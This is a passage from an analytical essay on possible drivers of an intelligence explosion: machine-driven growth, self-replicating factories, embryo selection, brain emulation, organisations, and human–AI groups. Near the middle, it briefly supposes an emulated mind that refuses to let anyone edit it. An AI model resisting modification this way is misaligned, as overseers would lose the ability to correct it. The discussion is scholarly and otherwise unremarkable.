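One criticism is that the mathematical result depends on whether a single exponent is above or below 1. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. If α is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. If it is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually fades unless technology keeps improving. Land, minerals and human approval could keep α below 1, since factories can't make more of them.

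As with the research equation, the threshold matters more to whether growth goes to infinity than to whether the next thousandfold increase happens. As the number of machines grows a thousandfold, output per machine falls by 29% if α is 0.95 and by 75% if α is 0.8. The larger fall would slow growth considerably, but a lot of growth could still happen first.

Essential tasks that machines cannot do are a bigger problem. Growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a line Vinding quotes from the economics of automation. For example, computers made arithmetic almost free, but growth in rich countries did not accelerate, because the economy still needed people for everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu's case therefore depends on very broad automation, including physical work.

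### Machinery that builds machinery

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the fastest version of physical growth in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined an assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost any structure, including another assembler, by putting atoms in place. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. With enough raw materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler noted that they would run out long before then.

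The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms freely. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but they make a limited range of products in water, so they only partly support Drexler. Drexler later argued that manufacturers did not need free-floating replicators and could use small factories instead, but nobody has built either.

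Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought start from more familiar technology in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

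| What doubles | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World population in the 1960s | About 35 years | Population statistics |
| World economy in the late 20th century | About 15 years | Economic statistics, as Hanson gives them |
| Robot factories | About 1 year | Forethought's estimate for current physical technology |
| World economy in the next growth mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Hanson's extrapolation from three jumps |
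| Tiny self-copying machines | Days or weeks | Forethought's comparison with living things and past cost trends |
| Drexler's assemblers | About 17 minutes | A thought experiment |

The evidence is weaker for the faster growth rates in this table. Annual doubling of robot factories is the most credible of the futuristic figures, and it would still multiply industry a thousandfold in ten years. But the factories would have to make or obtain every part they use, including computer chips. Mines, power lines and building permits would also have to keep up. If robots could make everything they needed except one component, and the supply of that component grew by 20% a year, the number of robots would soon grow by only 20% a year too.

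### Growth in things and growth in intelligence

Copying alone does not improve what is copied. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes in good conditions, but they get no better at designing bacteria as they multiply. Likewise, a factory that makes exact copies of itself grows exponentially, but its growth rate stays constant and no generation is more intelligent than the last. By the usual definition, this is not an intelligence explosion.

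Population growth is harder to classify. In Kremer's model, individuals do not become smarter, but a population of a billion solves problems that a population of a million could not, and the solutions help it grow. Hanson thinks people already call teams, cities and nations intelligent when they are good at a wide range of mental tasks. If so, each generation of humanity has created a more intelligent successor, and the process fails to count as an explosion only because it was slow until recent centuries. People who use "intelligence" only for individual minds would call the same history economic growth.

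One way to judge a particular case is to ask whether the new system can solve problems that the old one could not have solved in the same time. More robot factories pass this test only if they do something like build computers or laboratories for whoever does the research. The explosion Hadshar and Davidson describe could help in this way, because hardware shortages are a main obstacle to rapid progress in AI software. It also depends on intelligence from the start, because they assume AI has already taken over the mental work.

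The label matters in practice for Chalmers's worries about conflict between people and superintelligent machines. Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, asks readers to imagine the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000, with everything speeding up together. Each generation would then be only a little more powerful than the one before, as in the past, and old and young could manage their conflicts through familiar means like contracts. That works if the whole economy accelerates, but not if one machine or company pulls far ahead of everyone else, or if people keep living at their old pace while several generations of machines come and go.

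## Enhanced and emulated human minds

*The biological intelligence explosion*, a post on an internet forum, describes how humans could go through an intelligence explosion themselves. In this scenario, genetic engineers discover how to raise human intelligence. The people they enhance become better genetic engineers and discover further improvements, and so on.

Good's argument needs little change to fit this case. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a participant rewrote Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine", so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people. Somebody objected that even a person with an unheard-of IQ could not be an expert in every field at once, because learning each field takes time. This objection applies only to Good's definition, which covers a wider range of abilities than the loop requires.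 A more serious problem is that a person could be far ahead of everyone else without having the means to create anyone better, just as an ultraintelligent wasp might outdo other wasps at everything and still be unable to build a simple computer.

### Choosing embryos

The simplest genetic method is to select an embryo without altering its genes. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can take a few cells from each and read its DNA. The clinic then calculates each embryo's polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and implants the embryo with the highest score.

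In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. Choosing the best of ten embryos then adds 11.5 points on average, compared with choosing at random. The other figures in this table rest on the same assumption.

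| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Selecting the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, but the thousandth has only a one in a thousand chance, and even if it is the best, it will probably beat the previous best by very little.

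A spread of 7.5 points is a cautious assumption, since the blog post puts the actual spread among siblings at between 7 and 11. But the calculation also assumes that a clinic can detect those differences from the embryos' DNA. Around 2014, the genetic studies listed in *SRG 4* predicted only 1–2% of the variation in intelligence.

Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis with data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting among ten embryos on common genetic variants could gain at most 9 IQ points. Selecting with the best polygenic score of the time would have gained about 3. The expected gain for IVF patients was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, because they typically have about five embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant.

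*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation of 100,000 families in which the best of ten embryos gained 6 points. It notes that a person's score typically differs by 8 points when they retake the test 30 days later. This is a good reason for a couple not to expect much from the procedure, but the effect on a whole population remains because random errors in individual tests average out.

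Even a modest rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 11.5 points, there would be more than nine times as many such people. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives about 10% as the likely upper limit on the share of Americans who would ever use IVF for this. If one child in ten gained 6 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about a quarter, and none of the additional people would be ready to do research for roughly 25 years. Chip makers have expanded their research effort by far more than a quarter through hiring, so embryo selection is a much weaker way to get more research done.

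### Several generations in a laboratory

Hanson doubts that gains in human intelligence would continue for long. He expects each improvement to be harder than the last once people have used up the easy methods. Embryo selection fits this pattern because it can choose only among variants that the parents already carry. Once embryos have the favourable version of nearly all of these, selection can add little more.

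Shulman and Bostrom themselves expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the procedure:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
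3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

*Iterated embryo selection*, an article on an effective altruism website, notes that the technique compresses several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Ten rounds of six months each would take five years and, if every round added 11.5 points, would add 115 points in total. The actual gain would probably be lower because selection uses up the variation it depends on, although starting with a large and diverse group of donors would help.

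This answers part of Hanson's doubt, because gains can add up over many rounds before the useful variation runs out. It doesn't answer the objection that human generations are too long for an explosion. The driver here is a community of genetic researchers, and the gains don't feed back into research until the children of the final round grow up and learn genetics. The laboratory rounds make the improvement in each cycle much larger, but they lengthen the cycle from 25 years to about 30.

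A single step that large would still matter a great deal. Someone 115 points above today's average would be more than seven standard deviations above it, probably further than any of the eight billion people now alive. But IQ tests rank people against one another, so nobody knows what a score of 215 would mean in practice. Polygenic scores also come from studies of ordinary people and may mislead when selection pushes a trait far beyond the range they cover, so nobody can be sure of the result until the children grow up.

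The method also isn't available yet. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Biologists have made the most progress with mice. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by a different route, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and getting them to shed half their chromosomes. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would require such a procedure to work reliably many times in a row.

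If biological enhancement does work, the first generation of very intelligent people may not spend their careers on genetics. A commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion* expects that someone only moderately enhanced would find it easier to build an AI than to push biology further. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) warns that smarter people might speed up AI in general more than work on AI safety. Biological enhancement could then contribute to an explosion but drive it for at most one or two cycles.

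### Gene therapy, drugs and implants

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that within a couple of decades doctors may be able to alter dozens or hundreds of genes safely in adults, so that researchers could use their discoveries on themselves. For now, gene therapy can't reach every cell, sometimes changes the wrong gene, and provokes the immune system. Many of the variants linked to intelligence may also act mainly while the brain is forming, in which case changing them later would achieve little.

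The post argues that human brains have plenty of room for improvement because evolution had to limit their energy use. Food is now cheap, so people could feed a brain that used ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that the blood would have to deliver that energy. Blood leaving the brain has already lost almost as much oxygen as it safely can, so such a brain would need ten times the blood flow. That is about twice what the whole body uses on average. The post's author accepted that supplying and cooling such a brain might be a problem. But brains may not need much more energy to be much more capable, since, as someone else pointed out, Einstein's brain was physically much like everybody else's.

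Drugs and supplements have a very short cycle time, since a researcher who takes a pill in the morning might think better by lunchtime, but their effects seem to be small. *SRG 4* reports that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, would not be surprised if creatine added 3 IQ points in normal people, and a commenter gives an average of 3 to 4 points for programmes that correct iodine deficiency. These gains are one-off, because extra iodine does nothing once people have enough, and someone 3 points cleverer is not noticeably more likely to discover the next supplement.

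Brain–computer interfaces have more impressive results, but mostly in restoring abilities that patients have lost. *SRG 4* lists implants that relieve Parkinson's disease, let paralysed people communicate and write, and control robot arms. Bostrom doubts that interfaces will make healthy people superintelligent, because surgery carries serious risks and eyes, ears and fingers already move information in and out of the brain well. The tighter limit is probably the brain's ability to process that information. He also thinks one person could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

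An implant can create a feedback loop only if it makes its user better at designing implants, as in Yudkowsky's illustration of an intelligence explosion. An implant that lets a paralysed engineer type again may well help them contribute to that work, but it restores their earlier ability rather than raising it above that of their colleagues. If implants eventually give healthy engineers a large advantage, part of it may come from the computer the implant connects to.

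### People on computers

Brain emulation avoids most of these problems because it moves the mind out of the body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it, as the writer's brain does.

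Chalmers counts a brain emulation as AI. He doubts that emulation is an extendible method, but he lists several ways emulations could speed up the arrival of AI+. They could run on faster hardware or work in large clusters, and engineers might be able to modify them.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy that would result if emulation arrived before people understood the brain well enough to improve it much. Most emulated workers, or "ems", would be copies of a few hundred of the most productive people. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and the economy might double every month or so. Almost all of this growth would come from the ems' speed and number, because they would be hardly more intelligent than the people they copy.

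Comparing emulation with cloning shows most clearly how it differs from biological enhancement. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that parents who cloned an exceptional donor could have a child three or four standard deviations above average. The clone would share the donor's genes but none of the donor's knowledge, and would take about 25 years to grow up and train. A copy of an emulated engineer has all the original's training and memories, and can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on.

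Emulations meet the feedback condition in two ways. Emulated chip designers could design faster chips and then run on them, which is Solomonoff's loop with human minds in place of AI. Emulated programmers could also make the emulation software more efficient, so the same hardware could run more copies of them.

Both routes have limits. Making a chip takes months however fast its designers think. A one-day experiment seems to take almost three years to an em running a thousand times as fast as a person. The software loop depends on how much biological detail programmers can leave out before the emulation stops thinking properly. As Zanichelli and colleagues stress, nobody knows which details matter. If most are unnecessary, there may be room for many doublings, but if individual molecules matter, there may be room for very few.

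Cost also determines when any of this starts. An emulation that needs a whole supercomputer to think at a hundredth of human speed contributes almost nothing to research. The kind of growth Hanson describes requires that running an emulation cost less than employing the person it replaces.

### From faster minds to cleverer ones

Running minds faster and copying them need not produce an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense, which excludes gains in speed alone. A million fast copies of one physicist might solve many more problems than the physicist could, but none of them would be more intelligent. Anyone who counts the collective as a single intelligence, as Hanson does with companies and nations, could still call the result an intelligence explosion.

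Faster minds could also lead to cleverer ones. Koene (2011) argues that emulation gives researchers full access to every operation underlying a mind, so they can experiment with gradual changes to its abilities. Testing whether a particular change to the infant brain produces more capable adults would take about 20 years with a child, but only about a week with an emulation running a thousand times as fast. Researchers could also save a copy beforehand, test a hundred variations at once, and go back to the saved version if a change does harm.

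Emulations that have already been improved could join the experimenters. Emulations would then be a driver that improves itself, with a short cycle time. This would be an intelligence explosion in the full sense, and it would begin with human minds. Whether it continued would depend on returns to research, as with every other driver. Evolution tuned the brain's parts to work together, so a few changes might bring large gains while most others do damage. Each trial would also involve something that thinks, and may feel, as a person does, which gives the researchers and the emulations themselves a reason to refuse.

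Koene's point implies that emulation is more extendible than Chalmers's description suggests. Copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy cleverer, but a copy that people can edit and test quickly could be much easier to improve than a living brain. Chalmers allows for modified emulations, but treats modification as a separate method that has to supplement emulation.

### How far emulation has got

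*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is helping neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and checking it by hand took 44 person-years, according to the games website Playground.ru (*Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

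Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic, estimating that new methods of enlarging, colouring and tracing neurons could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion. But the mouse figure is a projection, and nobody has shown that the methods work on a whole human brain.

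Even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a brain, because it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly or how quickly each one responds. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Computers are less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with greatly simplified neurons.

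Recent demonstrations with flies show how much is missing. Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and said the combination produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which is hard to believe when Asimov Press allows five years for the mapping alone.

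Playground.ru also describes a programmer who connected a model of the newly mapped fly to the video game *Doom*. When the player's character is hurt, the program stimulates two neurons and changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections, which is meant to teach the model to avoid harm. The programmer warns that there is no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed a test of simple conditioning. This hobby project is weak evidence about what careful laboratories could do. But learning is essential to the argument, because an emulated scientist who could not form new memories would be useless for research.

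A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Human emulation is much further off, though Asimov Press and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both predict it within a few decades. These forecasts are not fully independent, since an Allen Institute scientist contributed to the roadmap that the institute describes. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

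*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations might provide trusted human thinking while people develop superintelligent AI. To do so, emulations would have to arrive much sooner than these forecasts suggest, unless AI progress slows sharply. Human emulations are therefore unlikely to start the first intelligence explosion, though they remain a useful test case for what an explosion requires.

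### What makes a mind artificial

Emulation is hard to classify because "artificial" can refer to at least three things: who designed a mind, what it is made of, and how it came into existence. Ordinary AI is artificial in all three senses, but enhanced and emulated humans are artificial in only some of them.

| Mind | Did people design it? | Is it non-biological? | Did people make it by technical means? |
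|---|---|---|---|
| Child from iterated embryo selection | Partly, by choosing among existing genes | No | Yes |
| Adult with a brain implant | Only the implant | Only the implant | Only the implant |
| Exact brain emulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modified brain emulation | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Trained AI model | Largely | Yes | Yes |

Chalmers distinguishes artificial from biological minds mostly by their material, with DNA as a rough test of what is biological. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines people gradually replacing parts of their brains until nothing biological remains. Such a person would become artificial in material but keep a human design, and there might be no particular day when this happened.

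If "artificial" refers to how a mind came into existence, an intelligence explosion needs artificial minds almost by definition. Each generation has to create the next, and any new mind that doesn't come from ordinary reproduction is artificial in this sense. This answer is correct but barely informative, because it applies equally to selected embryos and AI.

If "artificial" means designed, exact emulations could make research and economic growth much faster without having artificial minds. For individual minds to keep getting more intelligent, however, somebody has to change their design. An explosion could therefore start with evolved minds, but human or emulated engineers would design more of each new generation.

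A fast intelligence explosion probably needs minds that run on computers, but only for practical reasons. Biological enhancement could produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, and they might go on to produce others. It couldn't drive a fast explosion, mainly because each cycle takes decades. An emulation has the same design as a human brain, but its cycle might take days because people can copy, speed up, edit and restore it. Software has these advantages whether people wrote it or copied it from a brain. If biologists could copy a trained adult brain overnight, living tissue might do just as well.

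An exact emulation of a person would be an agent, because it would have that person's goals. Nobody would need to build those goals in, and they might sometimes interfere with its work. For example, the emulation might want a share of the profits, refuse to let anyone edit it, or lose interest in chip design. An intelligence explosion driven by emulations would therefore involve agents, but only because people are agents, which is no evidence that improving AI requires a system with its own goals.

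## Organisations and human–machine groups

A company also consists of people with goals of their own, but it can do things that no single person can, such as add staff, buy more computers, replace its leaders and outlive its founders. Some writers therefore think that companies and governments are superhuman, self-improving intelligences that have existed for a long time, and that anyone waiting for a machine to start an intelligence explosion has overlooked them.

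*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the usual argument about AI to organisations. Its author counts both people and information technology as parts of an organisation. Economists already model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are often very good at getting what they prefer. Many can also improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying decision-making software and funding AI research. The author concludes that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human and are working to become more so. Despite the title, this isn't very reassuring, because some of these organisations may have motives as inhuman as those people fear in an AI.

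The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He thinks the risk from a singularity is very small and is more concerned with getting corporations to behave responsibly. Most writers on the singularity use "artificial agent" only for AI systems, but in Kuipers's sense, a series of self-improving companies would be an intelligence explosion driven by artificial agents, even without computers.

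### Why companies have not exploded

Muehlhauser, quoted in the LessWrong post, gives two reasons for not counting organisations as superhuman. He defines superhuman intelligence as being at least as good as people at almost every skill, including persuasion and composing music, and no organisation is good at everything. Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains. An oil company is extremely good at drilling wells, but it needs thousands of people to do so and would be no use at writing novels.

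The post's answer is that only the skills relevant to an organisation's own goals should count. That makes the test too easy, since even a thermostat would pass it. But Muehlhauser's test, like Good's definition, is stricter than an intelligence explosion requires, because a company might be very good at developing AI even if nobody on its staff could write a tune.

Muehlhauser's other reason is that organisations are limited by their members, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The author replies that organisations have warehouses full of computers too. They do, but this reply changes the claim. If a company gets smarter mainly because its computers do, then the improvement is in the AI, which the company funds.

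Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a corporation can do far better than any individual when a task splits easily among many people. For example, Boeing can design a much better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. On tasks that do not split, a corporation is not much better than its best member. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would not have played much better than the strongest Go player it employed. Arbital puts corporate strategy in the same category as Go, which would explain why companies often make mistakes that some of their own employees can see.

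Corporations also think no faster than the people in them, and they can't redesign those people's brains. They can change their procedures, but this often leads to more bureaucracy. Very few companies have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital suggests that the results might embarrass overconfident managers. If so, companies are choosing not to use a way to think better, which is an example of what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater.

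A commenter on the post cited the physicist Geoffrey West's work, which found that cities become more productive per person as they grow, while companies suffer diminishing returns. Someone else suspected that the advantage of cities would disappear if you counted the farms and roads outside them that they rely on.

Communication is one likely reason why companies lose efficiency. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. Managers reduce the number of conversations by passing information up and down a hierarchy, but some of it gets lost. Computers can sometimes avoid this problem. For instance, a tree of directories can keep track of where everything is in a very large database, and the computing resources needed to run it rise only slightly faster than the amount of data. An organisation of AI systems might therefore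 grow much larger than a company of people before it became unwieldy. But a database can work this way because its data can be split into independent pieces, which is not true of many research problems.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: a mind much faster than a human one, a mind much better than a human one, and a collective of many smaller minds. Corporations most resemble the collective kind, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. But Bostrom reserves the term for a system that vastly outperforms every current one across many very general domains, so no existing company qualifies. He accepts that humanity today might look almost superintelligent by Stone Age standards. He expects better organisations mainly to help people solve other problems, including how to build AI.

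An organisation could still drive an explosion if it satisfied the four conditions. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists as an open question whether any organisation does. The feedback is probably too weak in a company that improves only its management, because new managers take years to hire and train, and another reorganisation gains little once everyone is in the right job. A company that improves its own AI has much stronger feedback, but mostly because of the AI.

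### Whether groups have an intelligence

The psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a group equivalent of individual intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), they put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation among the 40 groups in their first study and 44% among the 152 groups in their second. A single factor accounts for a similar share of the variation among individuals on ordinary mental tests.

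Woolley's team found that *c* had little to do with the members' average intelligence or with that of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when they shared the talking more evenly, and when they included more women. If this is right, a group could become considerably more intelligent even if none of its members did.

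Other psychologists have disputed this finding. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), who included Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a robust general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than the members' skills do.

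The pooled study is much larger, though some of the original researchers took part in it. Even if they are right about *c*, their finding gives only limited support to the idea that organisations could undergo an intelligence explosion. The groups were small, worked together for a few hours, and did not use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent. The known ways of raising *c* also soon reach their limits. For instance, a group cannot share speaking time any more evenly once everyone speaks for the same amount of time.

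### When people and AI do better together

Adding AI to a group might remove some of these limits. The most thorough evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

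When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually improved the results further, but when the AI outperformed people, adding people usually made the results worse. Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decision tasks than on creative tasks, such as writing a text, although only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

A better AI makes it harder for people to contribute. Suppose, for example, that a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The person has to judge which of them is right only when they disagree.

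| Accuracy of the AI alone | Best possible accuracy together | Disagreements the person must settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 97% | More than 79% |
| 99% | 99.7% | More than 98% |

In the last row, the person would do better to accept every answer the AI gave, unless they were extraordinarily good at spotting its rare mistakes.

Vaccaro's team covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used AI systems far weaker than today's. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a more recent field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This is a large benefit for one person, but the experiment did not test how well the AI would have done without people.

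Teams can also divide the work instead of having both members answer the same question. A researcher might choose an experiment and have the AI program it. Such a team can outperform either member working alone as long as each is better at some part of the job. It loses this advantage when the AI becomes better at every part, unless people are cheaper or there isn't enough AI capacity to do all the work.

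### A society of people and agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of collective thinking and did not require better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let people build on knowledge they had not worked out for themselves, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members. They think the usual picture of the singularity, in which one gigantic mind improves itself until it is godlike, is almost certainly wrong.

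Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain. He did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, so they conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". This doesn't follow, since a labourer may not understand how a dam holds back a river, but nobody would call the dam more intelligent than the labourer. To be more intelligent than the scribe, the system would have to solve problems that he could not, such as feeding a city through a bad harvest. It may well have done so, but the scribe's lack of understanding doesn't show that it did.

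Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Some groups would have one person directing many agents, and others would have many people and many agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. They therefore want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have clearly defined roles and AI systems that check one another.

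### Debates inside one model

The essay's main evidence from AI is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The researchers collected traces for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Another AI model then judged whether each trace contained features of a conversation, such as asking and answering questions, switching to a different point of view, or disagreeing.

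These features were much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary chatbots built from the same base models. After allowing for the problem and the length of the trace, the researchers found that questions and answers were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its ordinary counterpart, and changes of perspective were 21 points more common. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five "voices", including a sceptical one that checked the others' assumptions.

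Next, Kim and colleagues found a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They artificially strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning traces contained more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective.

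In a third set of experiments, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output came to include more self-questioning and disagreement with itself, although the training didn't reward either. Before this kind of training, the researchers trained some models on dialogues between several characters and others on monologues about the same problems. The models trained on dialogues improved faster. In one family of models, they reached 40% accuracy when the others were at about 18%.

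Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the better accuracy of reasoning models. The experiments don't quite establish this. Strengthening the surprise pattern changed both the accuracy and the style of the traces, so the model may have improved for some reason other than the debate. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, disagreements fell by slightly more than they had risen, but accuracy dropped only from 27.1% to 23.8%. It should have dropped further if debate were the main source of accuracy.

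The comparison between dialogues and monologues is better evidence that a conversational format helps. But it used small models on simple tasks, and in the other model family, a model without this head start eventually caught up. A monologue with as many second thoughts might also have worked just as well.

It is also unclear whether the voices amount to a society. Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. This shows that the judge can count speakers when there are several, but not that a text written by one model contains several. A mathematician working alone might also write "wait, that can't be right" in a notebook. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

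Real societies have advantages over these models because their members know different things, have different interests, and can keep records after a conversation ends. The voices in a model's reasoning trace all come from one network and draw on the same knowledge. At most, the experiments show that one model reasons better when it simulates a debate. They provide little evidence about whether a trillion agents would reason better than a thousand, or whether people would add anything to such a group.

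### What remains for people to do

Good's argument works equally well if a thousand machines together design the next one, so the essay's objection to one gigantic mind doesn't refute the basic loop, in which machines design better machines. The objection does apply to predictions that one AI system will far outpace all others. In Arbital's example, a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to do research 100 times as fast. In two months, it could make almost 17 years of progress at the old speed. Evans and colleagues offer historical precedents against this scenario, but in none of those cases could one group suddenly think 100 times as fast as everyone else.

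The precedents were also slow. About 4,700 years passed between the first writing in Sumer and Gutenberg's printing press. These transitions count as intelligence explosions in the essay's broad sense, but they were too slow to count in the usual sense. If the next transition is much faster, it will probably be because people can copy and improve AI agents much faster than they can raise children or reform institutions. The essay does not estimate how quickly the transition would happen or how returns to research would change along the way.

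The essay rejects the idea that a single machine would drive an intelligence explosion, but it relies on artificial agents far more heavily than Good did. According to the essay, most of the minds involved will be non-biological. With a trillion artificial agents and eight billion people, people would be less than 1% of the total. The essay doesn't consider whether AI services without goals of their own could do the same work.

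A small minority can still be essential, as pilots are on a passenger jet. Evans and colleagues insist that people will remain involved, but this is mostly a recommendation about how to design institutions. They also say that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. If that is true, AI systems could fill all of these roles, and people would not need to remain involved. The experiments Vaccaro's team reviewed suggest that once AI was better than people at a job, organisations would often get better decisions by leaving the job to the AI.

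The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen had given a stronger reason to expect people to remain involved. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, he argued that intelligence depends on constant, detailed interaction with the outside world, so a program shut inside a computer could not become superintelligent by redesigning itself. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain. People would supply much of its contact with the world.

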